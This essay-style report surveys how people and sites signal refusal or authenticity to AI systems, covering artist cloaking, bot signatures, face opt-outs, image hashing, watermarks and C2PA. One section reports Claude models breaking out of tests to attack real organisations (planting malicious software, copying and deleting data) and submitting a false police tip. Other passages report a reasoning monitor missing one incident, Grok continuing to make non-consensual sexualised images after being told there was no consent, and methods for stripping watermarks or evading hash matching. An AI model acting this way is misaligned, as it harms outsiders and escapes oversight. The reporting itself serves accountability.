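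The software first makes a copy of her drawing in a very different style, for example that of Van Gogh. It then searches for a pattern of tiny changes to the original's pixels. If *x* is the drawing, *x_T* is the copy in the other style, and Φ is the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers describing it, Glaze looks for the change δ that makes this distance as small as possible:

distance between Φ(x + δ) and Φ(x_T)

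*Glaze* (Shan et al., 2023) introduced a tool that alters a drawing while limiting how visible the change may be. The altered drawing looks almost the same to a person, but the model's numerical representation of it can resemble that of a Van Gogh, so a generator trained on it learns the wrong style. The paper reported that the tool disrupted more than 92% of imitation attempts under normal conditions, and more than 85% when the imitator tried to counter it.

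Later tests were much less favourable. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr, 2024) tested simple ways of removing the protection, such as adding noise to a picture and then enlarging it with ordinary software. People who compared the results found that imitations based on the cleaned pictures were often about as good as those based on unprotected ones. The Chicago team has updated Glaze, but an artist cannot update copies that other people have already downloaded, and an imitator can keep those copies until somebody finds a way around the old version.

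The same team's Nightshade tool is meant to damage models that train on pictures without permission, for instance by making a dog register as a cat. In 2025 another group presented LightShed, which detected Nightshade's changes in 99.98% of its test images and could largely remove them. Glaze and Nightshade may still deter a careless imitator or raise a company's costs, but using them takes computing time for every picture and leaves the artist's audience with a slightly worse version, with the changes most visible in areas of flat colour.

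### Crawlers and agents that identify themselves

The signal can also come from the machine, in the form of a cryptographic signature that proves who operates it. The main design, known as Web Bot Auth, works like this:

1. The operator creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed web address.
2. Its crawler or agent uses the private key to sign each request. The signature covers the name of the site and expires after a short time.
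3. The site fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches.
4. The site applies whatever rule its owner has chosen for that operator, such as admitting it, charging it or turning it away.

Nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature, so a stranger's crawler cannot pass as OpenAI's. The IETF set up a working group on this signing method in 2025, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which browses websites on a user's behalf, already signs its requests. The deployer has to do most of the work, though the site still needs software to check signatures. Readers do not have to do anything.

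But a signature identifies only operators that want to be identified. A site must still decide how to treat unsigned requests, which include those from nearly all human readers. A dishonest crawler can pose as a person if the site lets them in, but demanding a signature from anything that looks automated may exclude a student's research crawler or a small, little-known archive. A valid signature also doesn't show what the operator will do with the pages.

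Identifying its agent can hurt an honest operator too, because a site can then block the agent. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, claiming that Perplexity's shopping agent disguised itself as an ordinary browser on Amazon's site. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer. This argument has some merit, since a shop might block agents merely because they compare prices. But it concerns what access agents should have, and disguise prevents the site from taking any part in that decision.

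### Claude models in real systems during tests

An agent that can fill in forms and run programs can do more harm than a crawler that copies too many pages. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's own report, says that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts the review had missed. It then searched some 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity.

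In all four, the model's task was to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. Anthropic's September report describes what followed:

| Model | What happened to outsiders | How the model's reasoning treated signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and it entered a security company's database | Repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite strong evidence |
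| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | It broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | Concluded that it was in a replica of the internet, then stopped on realising that this was wrong |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in the same depth |

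In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often in its reasoning, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic called this *biased reasoning*, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. Anthropic also found *recklessness*, a willingness to pursue the task even where that could cause harm. It found no attempt by the model to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task.

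These organisations had no signal to send. There is no standard marker for showing an AI agent that a company is real, and they had no reason to think they needed one. Their systems produced plenty of evidence during normal operation, but the models mostly discounted it and treated the organisations as absent by default.

A signal might have helped in one case. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often. But a realistic simulation could contain the same clues, and a model that tends to explain away evidence could do the same with a signal. Anthropic concluded that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

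### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) disclosed a less severe set of cases. Claude models had, among other things, got around restrictions on data and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and attributed most of them to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

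In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. On 18 July the model filled in the form there, claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the page contained no description. The test's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

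The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the tip was sent. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families. The harm was small, but the police had to search their records and meet the company's representatives over a test they had never agreed to join.

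The department could have protected the form with a puzzle or a login, but either would also have put off some genuine witnesses, who may be frightened, in a hurry or determined to stay anonymous. Robots.txt cannot reserve a form for people with something true to report.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic instead turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing its training. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that the White House, which Anthropic had briefed, directed AI companies to secure their systems. Cutting the connection protects every outsider from these tests, including those who have never heard of Anthropic, and requires no money or effort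 from them.

That remedy is not available for customers' agents, most of which need the live web to be useful. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in the cybersecurity incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything, and its released products have safeguards that the tests lacked. In Anthropic's tests, its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on that reasoning and classified the surroundings as simulated. In a replica of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Anthropic's newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%.

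## Registering a face or voice in order to be left alone

Someone who wants face-recognition software to ignore her has to provide an image of her face, because the software can't exclude her until it can tell her apart from everyone else. The same is true of a voice or a private photograph. A site owner, by contrast, can refuse a crawler without identifying herself. So a person who objects to a company holding her *biometric data*, the bodily measurements that identify her, may have to give the company more of it, often with proof of identity.

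### Removal from a face-search engine

PimEyes is a search engine for faces. Anyone can upload a stranger's photograph and find other pictures of that person on the web. Face search and removal generally work like this:

1. The engine collects pictures from public websites, and a neural network turns each face into a *template*, a list of numbers. Two photographs of the same person should give similar templates.
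2. A user uploads a photograph, and the engine makes a template of that face too.
3. The engine returns the pictures whose templates are closer to the new one than a set threshold.
4. To opt out, a person submits her own photograph, and the engine hides any result that matches it.

An alert from the Cook County State's Attorney (2024), the chief prosecutor for the Chicago area, explains how to opt out of PimEyes. The applicant sends a photo of her face, ideally a selfie, and a passport or identity card with everything but the face blurred. The alert advises her to send a screenshot of the selfie, which removes hidden data such as where she took it, and to leave out her name.

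Without an identity check, a stranger could remove someone who wants people to find her. But a 2025 letter from the Office of Senator Blackburn asked, if PimEyes required this check for opting out, what it was doing to make sure that users were searching for themselves. The letter also noted that one paid plan alerts subscribers when a new photo of a face appears, which a stalker could use to follow someone. Slashdot's *PimEyes 'Made a Public Rolodex of Our Faces'. Should You Opt Out?* quotes a columnist who opted out but resented having to give more personal information to leave a collection she had never agreed to join.

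According to the same column, the head of PimEyes said that the company does not keep the information people provide to opt out. But without a stored template of a person's face, the search engine can only delete her current results. To keep her out of future results, it has to retain some measurement of her face to compare with the new pictures its crawler finds.

Even a lasting block will miss some pictures. Suppose the engine fails to match 2% of a woman's photographs, perhaps because she is wearing sunglasses or is much younger in them. If 50 pictures of her are online and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one stays visible is:

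1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

Biometric Update's *PimEyes owner insists on ethical use of facial recognition search site* describes Scarlett, whose photos kept appearing in searches after she had tried to remove them. PimEyes's paid plans cost $90 to $300 a month, which she called "extortion". She used its free opt-out, and PimEyes emailed her in April 2022 to say that it had removed her results. One picture can be enough to reveal her name or employer. A looser threshold for matching faces would catch more of her photos but would also hide photos of people who look like her.

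### Likeness detection on YouTube

YouTube uses face recognition to help people find AI-generated videos of themselves. To enrol, a person must be over 18, own or manage a channel, and provide a government ID and a short video of her face. Verification can take five days. YouTube then searches each newly uploaded video once for her face and lists possible matches for her to review. She can ask YouTube to remove a video, but it may refuse, for example if it judges the video to be parody.

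The search also has to scan other people's faces, including children's, to check whether they match someone who has enrolled. YouTube says that it immediately discards scans that don't match and cannot use them to identify anyone else. It keeps the enrolled person's video, legal name and template for up to three years after she last signs in, unless she withdraws first. According to the help page, the search detects only faces, and voice detection will follow in 2026.

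YouTube extended the tool to a pilot group of politicians and journalists in March 2026, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). In May it announced that all adult creators would be able to join, as Biometric Update's *YouTube broadens biometric likeness protection against AI deepfakes* reports. This helps people whom fraudsters impersonate every week, because nobody can watch every upload. A teacher with no channel can still file a privacy complaint, but she has to find the video herself.

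### "_nomap", smart glasses and tags that people wear

An opt-out attached to the thing it protects can make a register unnecessary. Google's "_nomap" is an early example. Phones determine their location partly from nearby Wi-Fi networks, so Google and other companies keep maps of those networks. In 2011, under pressure from European privacy regulators, Google let owners opt out by adding "_nomap" to the end of their network's name. A phone can detect the opt-out in "Smith_nomap" without identifying Smith.

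The owner still has to learn that the map exists, rename the network and reconnect every device in the house. Microsoft used a different marker, "_optout", so opting out with both companies required a name such as "Smith_optout_nomap". Apple adopted "_nomap" only in 2024, after Erik Rye and Dave Levin of the University of Maryland showed that outsiders could use its system to collect the locations of more than two billion Wi-Fi access points. They also recommended that routers randomize their broadcast identifiers, which would protect owners who had never heard of the suffix.

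People have no comparable suffix for their faces, and smart glasses make it harder to know when to object. Meta's Ray-Ban glasses have a small light that comes on while they are recording, but a passer-by has to notice it and know what it means. 404 Media reported in 2025 that a hobbyist was disabling the light for about $60. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected the glasses to PimEyes and other services to find strangers' names and home addresses. They did not release the program, but they published instructions for opting out of the services it used, so people who did not want to be identified again had to send in photographs of themselves.

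Researchers have built several kinds of "do not record" tag. In *Respectful Cameras* (2007), Jeremy Schiff and colleagues gave people coloured hats or vests, which software tracked to cover the wearer's face. The system worked without identifying anyone, but everyone who wanted privacy had to wear a tag and keep it in view. In 2014, Ashwin Ashok and colleagues proposed a less conspicuous version, a wearable beacon that uses infrared light to signal the wearer's refusal to cameras.

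A radio signal can pass through a coat, but it doesn't show which face in a picture belongs to the sender. *I-Pic* (2016), by Paarijaat Aditya and colleagues, solved this by returning to face recognition. The person's phone broadcasts by Bluetooth that she is nearby and has a privacy preference. The camera's software compares the faces in the picture with a template of her face that she made earlier, using encryption to limit what either side learns, and blurs her face if it matches. The system works only if she has a phone with the right software and has enrolled her face, and the photographer has a compatible camera.

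The glasses could instead protect bystanders by default, without requiring them to wear or register anything. *BystandAR* (2023), by Matthew Corbett and colleagues, uses the wearer's gaze and voice to identify whom the wearer is talking to, then hides everyone else's face from the headset's apps. In a small test with 16 participants, it protected about 98% of bystanders and left about 96% of the people in conversation visible. A wearer who wants to film strangers would not choose such a system, so a manufacturer would have to build it in.

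### Fingerprints of intimate images

Victims of intimate image abuse often know exactly which picture they want to stop. StopNCII, a free service that a British charity launched in 2021, lets adults block a picture without sending it to anyone. It relies on a *hash*, a short code that software computes from a file:

1. The victim selects the picture on her phone or computer.
2. Software on the device shrinks the picture to a rough pattern of light and dark and converts the pattern into 256 bits, each of which is 0 or 1. The picture stays on the device.
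3. StopNCII receives the hash and shares it with the platforms that have joined.
4. Each platform hashes its users' pictures in the same way and looks for hashes that are nearly the same.
5. If it finds one, it checks the picture against its rules and can remove it or block the upload.

PDQ, the method for still pictures, is a *perceptual* hash, which gives similar pictures similar codes. Resizing or compressing a picture usually changes only a few bits of its code. Platforms count the positions in which two codes differ and commonly treat 31 or fewer as a match. If the bits of unrelated pictures behaved like coin tosses, their codes would differ in about 128 positions, so accidental matches should be rare. For videos, StopNCII uses a stricter kind of hash that changes completely with any change to the file.

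Cropping a picture heavily or flipping it left to right can stop PDQ from matching it. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2022), Shubham Jain, Ana-Maria Cretu and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye attacked several perceptual hashes. They could change more than 99.9% of images enough to escape a match while keeping the content recognisable. Platforms could accept looser matches, but they would then flag many innocent pictures.

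Generative AI causes a deeper problem because a hash protects against only one picture. Someone with an ordinary holiday photograph can generate a hundred different nude images, and each needs its own hash. The victim also needs a copy of an image to hash it, and she may not know that the image exists. Hashing works better against the spread of a known picture, because one submission covers every participating platform, whereas she would otherwise have to report the picture to each platform separately.

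### OpenAI's changes to Sora 2

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*, reported that copyright owners would have to opt out if they did not want the generator to use their work, including their characters.

Living people were supposed to have the opposite default, under which only those who wanted to appear in videos had to enrol. A user did so by recording her face and voice to create a "cameo", which OpenAI later renamed a character, and chose who could use it. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* says that she could withdraw access at any time and that the company took measures to block depictions of public figures. According to *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article from the University of Miami's law review, the influencer Jake Paul offered his likeness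 this way and got more than a billion views in six days.

The rule did not always work. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports that the actor Bryan Cranston told his union, SAG-AFTRA, that users had generated videos of him although he had never opted in. In a joint statement of 20 October, reprinted in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025), OpenAI expressed regret for these "unintentional generations". Cranston had to find the failure and report it himself, and most people do not have a union and talent agencies to take up their complaint.

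OpenAI had already begun to change its approach to characters. In early October its chief executive, Altman, promised the owners of characters more detailed control, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", but warned that some videos would still get through (*Sora update #1*). OpenAI also stopped users from recreating Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter Bernice complained (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*). NPR (2025) reported that OpenAI would block well-known characters on its public feed and take down existing videos that broke the new policy.

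| Who wanted to be left alone | What they had to do at launch | What they had to do after the October changes |
|---|---|---|
| The owner of a character | Opt out | Nothing, once the promised controls worked |
| A living person | Nothing under the policy, but report any failure | The same, with stronger blocks |
| The family of a dead public figure | Find the videos and complain | Ask OpenAI to block the likeness |

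The rule in the last row is still an opt-out, and it protects only people whose families are able and willing to act. OpenAI shut down the app in April 2026 and ended developers' access in September, so there is no long record of how well the revised rules worked.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, can reply publicly to posts on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began replying to other people's photographs by asking Grok to put the people pictured in bikinis or otherwise undress them. Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn report on the news site Techdirt that Musk joined in by having Grok put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini, and replied "perfect".

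The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not check whether each image was based on a real person or whether that person had agreed, so this is not a count of victims. At that rate, Grok produced about three such images a second, faster than a person could report them.

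Women in the photographs could ask the user to delete the image, report it to X, make their accounts private or stop posting pictures. Objecting to Grok directly did not reliably work. The writer Ashley St. Clair alleges in a lawsuit against xAI that Grok promised to stop after she objected, then kept producing sexualised images of her.

On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation on X to paying users, so fewer people could make such images, but the women in them had no more say. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia the next day, though both later restored access. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. On 14 January California's attorney general opened another, and X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The European Commission began proceedings on 26 January.

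The new restriction was supposed to protect a woman in a photograph on X without her having to do anything. To test it, Reuters reporters uploaded pictures of themselves and colleagues to Grok and told it that the people shown had not consented. Grok still produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 requests, and for 29 of 43 in a later round. The reporters used Grok directly, not through its public account on X, which had become stricter. Because they had told Grok plainly that there was no consent, the failure lay in how it responded.

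xAI has put much of the blame on users. Musk said that people who used Grok to make illegal material would suffer consequences, and police have since arrested several, in some cases after reports from X. Victims are suing xAI itself, and by July 2026, according to Masnick and colleagues, it was suing one of its users.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime, subject to certain conditions, to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images when the person shown asks.

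The request must be in writing and include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a statement that the person believes in good faith that it is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "any known identical copies". The victim must find the image and give the platform her details, though she does not have to enrol her face. The law firm Orrick points out in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is unclear. A cropped or mirrored copy may not count as identical, and a new fake made from the same photograph does not.

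The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this part. A platform can face penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). If a platform neither removes the images nor replies within 48 hours, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells the victim to report it on a government website, which means filling in another form.

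Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a check of 16 apps and platforms that found some way to report fake nudes on all but Apple's App Store. Some reporting forms were hard to find, and Bluesky's required an account, so a victim might have to join the network where someone had posted her picture.

Filing a form does not guarantee removal. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers posted AI-generated nudes on X and then reported them. X removed all 25 images reported for breach of copyright within about a day, but none of the 25 reported as non-consensual nudity within three weeks. Only the copyright complaints carried a legal threat. The Act now adds one for non-consensual nudity, which is a good reason to expect better results, but so far there is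 little public data on how often platforms comply. Advocates told Axios that platforms' decisions lack transparency (*What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law*, 2026).

The Act may also lead to too many removals. Platforms risk a fine for leaving up an unlawful image but are protected if they remove a lawful one in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that this would encourage platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". She worries about false reports against trans people, sex workers and political speech. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asks companies to publish figures on the requests they receive, which would help show whether they remove too much or too little.

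The Act's criminal part has produced some results. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). In September a court gave James Strahler 15 years in the first sentencing under the Act (Cole, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, 2026). His crimes also included threats of violence against numerous victims. The Act's maximum for publishing an image of an adult is two years, so his sentence is a poor guide to what a typical offender would face.

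### Banning the tool, requiring consent and keeping registries

On 20 May 2026 the FTC sent letters warning 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn pictures of clothed people into fake nudes that they appeared to have broken the law by failing to offer a removal process. Under the platform rules, a business whose purpose is to make nude images of people without their consent can therefore be in violation for not giving them a way to request removal. Removal also comes after the harm, since other people may have seen and saved the image by the time the victim finds it.

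Minnesota has tried to ban nudify tools, so that victims don't have to discover anything or ask anyone for help. In July 2026 xAI sued to block the law. Masnick, a critic of both Grok and nudify apps, thinks the law is far too broad and probably violates the constitutional protection of free speech. General image editors can also remove clothing from a picture, so a law has to define the banned use without outlawing most editing software. Britain instead targets the person who requests the image. Since February 2026, it has been a crime there to create such an image of an adult without consent.

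Other laws require companies to get consent before collecting any biometric data. Under a 2008 Illinois law, for example, a person can sue a private company that scans her face without her written agreement. She doesn't need to register a refusal under such a rule, because the company can't treat silence as consent. But a system such as YouTube's must examine everyone's face to find the few people who have enrolled, so a strict reading of the consent rule could stop a service that protects people from impersonation.

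Bans and consent rules also have little effect on existing copies of image generators, which run on home computers and can't be recalled once thousands of people have downloaded them. A victim whose picture is spreading can send its hash to StopNCII the same night, and participating platforms can block the picture whether it came from Grok, an anonymous programmer's model or a former partner's camera. The best argument for registries is that they help people now, whatever developers do. Victims would still need them for real photographs even if every image generator refused to undress anyone. Someone in hiding may reasonably decide that a registry that requires her name and face is too dangerous, but a hash computed on her own phone reveals much less.

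The argument supports offering registries and making them cheap, private and shared between platforms. It is a much weaker justification for a company that runs its own generator to rely on them, because the company can refuse the request before an image exists. In Grok's case, the same business controlled the tool that made the images and the network that spread them, so it could have stopped without a list of women who objected.

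## Proving that a person or a photograph is real

Many fakes do harm only when people believe them, although a fake nude harms the person it depicts even if everyone knows it is fake. In early July 2026, a fake photograph of the American senator Mitch McConnell on life support spread on social media. Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026) recount in *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* that detection tools eventually caught it because it carried an invisible mark that some AI generators add. A few days later, McConnell's office released a genuine photograph to end the speculation. Some tools found no trace of AI in it and others reported a low probability that it was AI-generated, but none could prove it was real.

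Developers can mark AI-generated content, or people can mark their own work as authentic. Marking AI-generated content requires little of outsiders, but a forger can remove the mark or use a generator that doesn't add one. A forger gains nothing by removing a mark of authenticity, but everyone with something genuine to show has to obtain one. Websites face a similar choice when they want to know whether a visitor is human.

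### How a text watermark works

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word from a list of candidates, and a random number normally settles the choice. A statistical watermark replaces that number with one that only the holder of a secret key can reproduce. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed this version in 2022:

1. The software combines the key with the last few words and computes a number *r*, between 0 and 1, for each candidate.
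2. If *p* is the probability the model gave a candidate, the software picks the one with the highest r^(1/p). Over many texts, this selects each word as often as the model would have anyway.
3. To check a text, someone with the key recomputes *r* for every word in it. The average is about 0.5 in ordinary text and higher in watermarked text.

Suppose every choice is between two equally likely words, such as "overcast" and "grey". The chosen word always has the higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1, and that higher number averages two thirds. Ordinary text would almost never average that high over 200 words, but it would about 3% of the time over ten words, so short passages give unreliable results.

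Claude uses a related method from Google DeepMind, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The watermark leaves little trace in code or factual statements, where the model has few free choices, and a complete rewrite removes it. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), notes that paraphrasing can defeat every kind of text watermark. People who run open models on their own computers can also leave watermarks out.

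Image watermarks are patterns hidden in the pixels. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) recommends stress-testing them with AI editing, which can damage the pattern. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make genuine material look synthetic. For example, someone who wants to discredit a real photograph could make a trivial change to it with an AI tool that marks its output, then circulate the marked copy.

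Honest writers' work can also carry an AI watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own drafts could cause those drafts to be marked as AI-generated. Anthropic says that light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words to detect, but confirms that translations carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word. A woman who writes an article in Thai and has Claude translate it into English will therefore publish watermarked text, even though the ideas and argument are hers.

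### The marking duties in Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form, with an exception for tools that only assist with standard editing. Deployers must label deepfakes, and they must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility for it. People must also be able to tell when they are dealing with a chatbot.

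These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The law gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, according to BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today*.

The accompanying code of practice, published on 10 June, is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). About 190 organisations have signed it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the code's drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, for text. One drafter, Kalina Bontcheva, said that watermarking reduces quality only in shorter texts.

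Providers pay for these marks, but outsiders can't necessarily read them. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic offers a free checker for files but limits its text detector to organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and universities, plus some businesses. A student accused of using Claude would have to ask one of them to run the check. A negative result would not prove that she wrote the text herself, since she could have used a different model or rewritten Claude's output.

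### How content credentials follow a photograph

The leading way to mark genuine photographs is the C2PA standard, which some photographers also use to refuse AI training. It attaches a signed record, or *content credential*, to a file. AI companies use it to label their output too, so what matters is what the record contains. For a news photograph it works like this:

1. **Capture.** The camera records facts such as the device and the time, and computes a hash of the picture. It signs this record with a private key, and a certificate vouches that the key belongs to that make of camera.
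2. **Editing.** Compatible software adds a record of each change, such as a crop, links it to the earlier record and signs the result.
3. **Publication.** The newspaper can add its own signature before posting the file.
4. **Verification.** A reader's software recomputes the hash, checks the signatures and looks up the signers on a list of trusted ones.

A valid credential shows who signed the file and whether the protected parts have changed since. The picture can still mislead, because a photographer can stage a scene in front of a signing camera.

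A picture's provenance credentials are easily lost before it reaches viewers. At a workshop that Schellmann and Kshirsagar helped organise, an engineer from a North American newsroom said its intake software had deleted the credentials until the supplier fixed it. The newsroom's publishing system then removed them anyway. Many social networks also strip them. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that even if the credentials survive, saving the picture in another format changes the hash. An invisible watermark can help software find lost credentials in an online database, but only if somebody has kept a copy there.

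Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found more serious faults. They could replace the timestamp on a signed picture without detection. Nikon revoked a certificate after a photographer showed how to make one of its cameras sign an AI image. Months later, one approved checking tool still showed the signature as valid, while another showed it as invalid. A picture from an official pilot in Arizona passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

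Some of the faults come from attempts to protect privacy. The standard makes checks for revoked certificates optional because an online check can reveal what someone is looking at. It also lets a camera leave location data outside the signature so that the photographer can delete it later, which allowed the researchers to insert a false location. They propose ways to fix both faults without giving up privacy, and some of their suggestions have already gone into the standard and Google's Pixel 10 Pro. Until the remaining faults are fixed, they advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence.

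### Photographers who cannot or dare not sign

WITNESS, a human-rights group that trains people to film abuses, helped develop C2PA and supports marking. It sees footage of real atrocities dismissed as fake so often that its *Reclaiming trust together* (2026) calls such denial a dominant threat in the conflicts it documents. A sound credential would help a photographer answer the accusation that an image is fake.

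WITNESS's *Tomorrow's great digital divide* (2025) argues that much online material will never have a credential. Older recordings predate the technology, some people lack suitable tools, and others could be in danger if they used them. According to Schellmann and Kshirsagar, photographers sent to hostile places today deliberately get cameras without C2PA, because the data could help someone track them, "so the most dangerous reporting arrives looking the least verified".

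A WITNESS report published in July 2026 uses fictional scenarios to show how people's identities could be exposed. In one, quoted in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, a documentary maker enters her name when she installs editing software. The software attaches her name to every file she exports, and the setting to turn this off is in a panel she has never opened. When she tries to send a clip of a labour dispute anonymously to a press freedom group, the file includes her name.

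Removing the name may not protect a person's privacy, because times, places and device details across many published photographs can reveal their movements even when no single file does. Checking a picture can also leave a record on somebody's server of who looked at it and from where. These are scenarios rather than documented cases, and C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* points out that the standard requires no sensitive information and allows anonymous signing. The filmmaker's problem came from a default setting, which the software's maker could change without altering the standard. But a government could still demand names, and WITNESS notes that this would not require changing the standard either.

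WITNESS also wants to limit what else people use credentials for. According to its *Our Work on AI*, in October 2026 it urged the European Commission not to use C2PA to manage copyright, because of the risks to creators' anonymity and safety.

### How an unmarked photograph becomes suspect

As more people mark genuine photographs, a photograph without a mark becomes weaker evidence, even if nothing about it has changed. Let *g* be the share of all photographs that are genuine and *s* the share of those with a credential. Let *w* be the share of fakes that carry a detectable AI mark. If no fake has a false credential, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a photograph with no mark of either kind is fake:

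(1 − g)(1 − w) ÷ [(1 − g)(1 − w) + g(1 − s)]

Here are some invented figures, with 80% of photographs genuine throughout:

| Genuine photographs with a credential | Fakes with an AI mark | Chance that an unmarked photograph is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 0% | 33% |
| 90% | 0% | 71% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% |

At first, viewers judge pictures from a photographer who never adopts credentials to be probably real. By the third row, they judge them to be probably fake, only because other photographers adopted credentials. Marking AI output completely reverses this in the last row, so watermarks on AI output can protect people who don't sign their own work. However, forgers are the most likely to remove those marks. If only half of fakes stayed marked, the figure would be 56%.

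The calculation also assumes that the viewer knows nothing else about the picture. If no photographer in a war zone carries a signing camera, *s* is zero for pictures from there, and a missing credential is no evidence of whether they are real. An editor may know this, but someone scrolling through a feed probably won't. Young and colleagues accept that some legitimate media will lack credentials, and they call for research into displays and for public education to stop people from discrediting it. Kaye and Dixon (2025), in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, also warn that missing credentials can lower trust.

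### Students who have to prove they wrote their own essays

AI-text detectors judge writing that carries no mark, and the writer has to respond if a detector gets it wrong. Many early detectors measured how predictable the words were, since language models tend to produce likely ones. People writing in a second language often do the same because they know fewer words.

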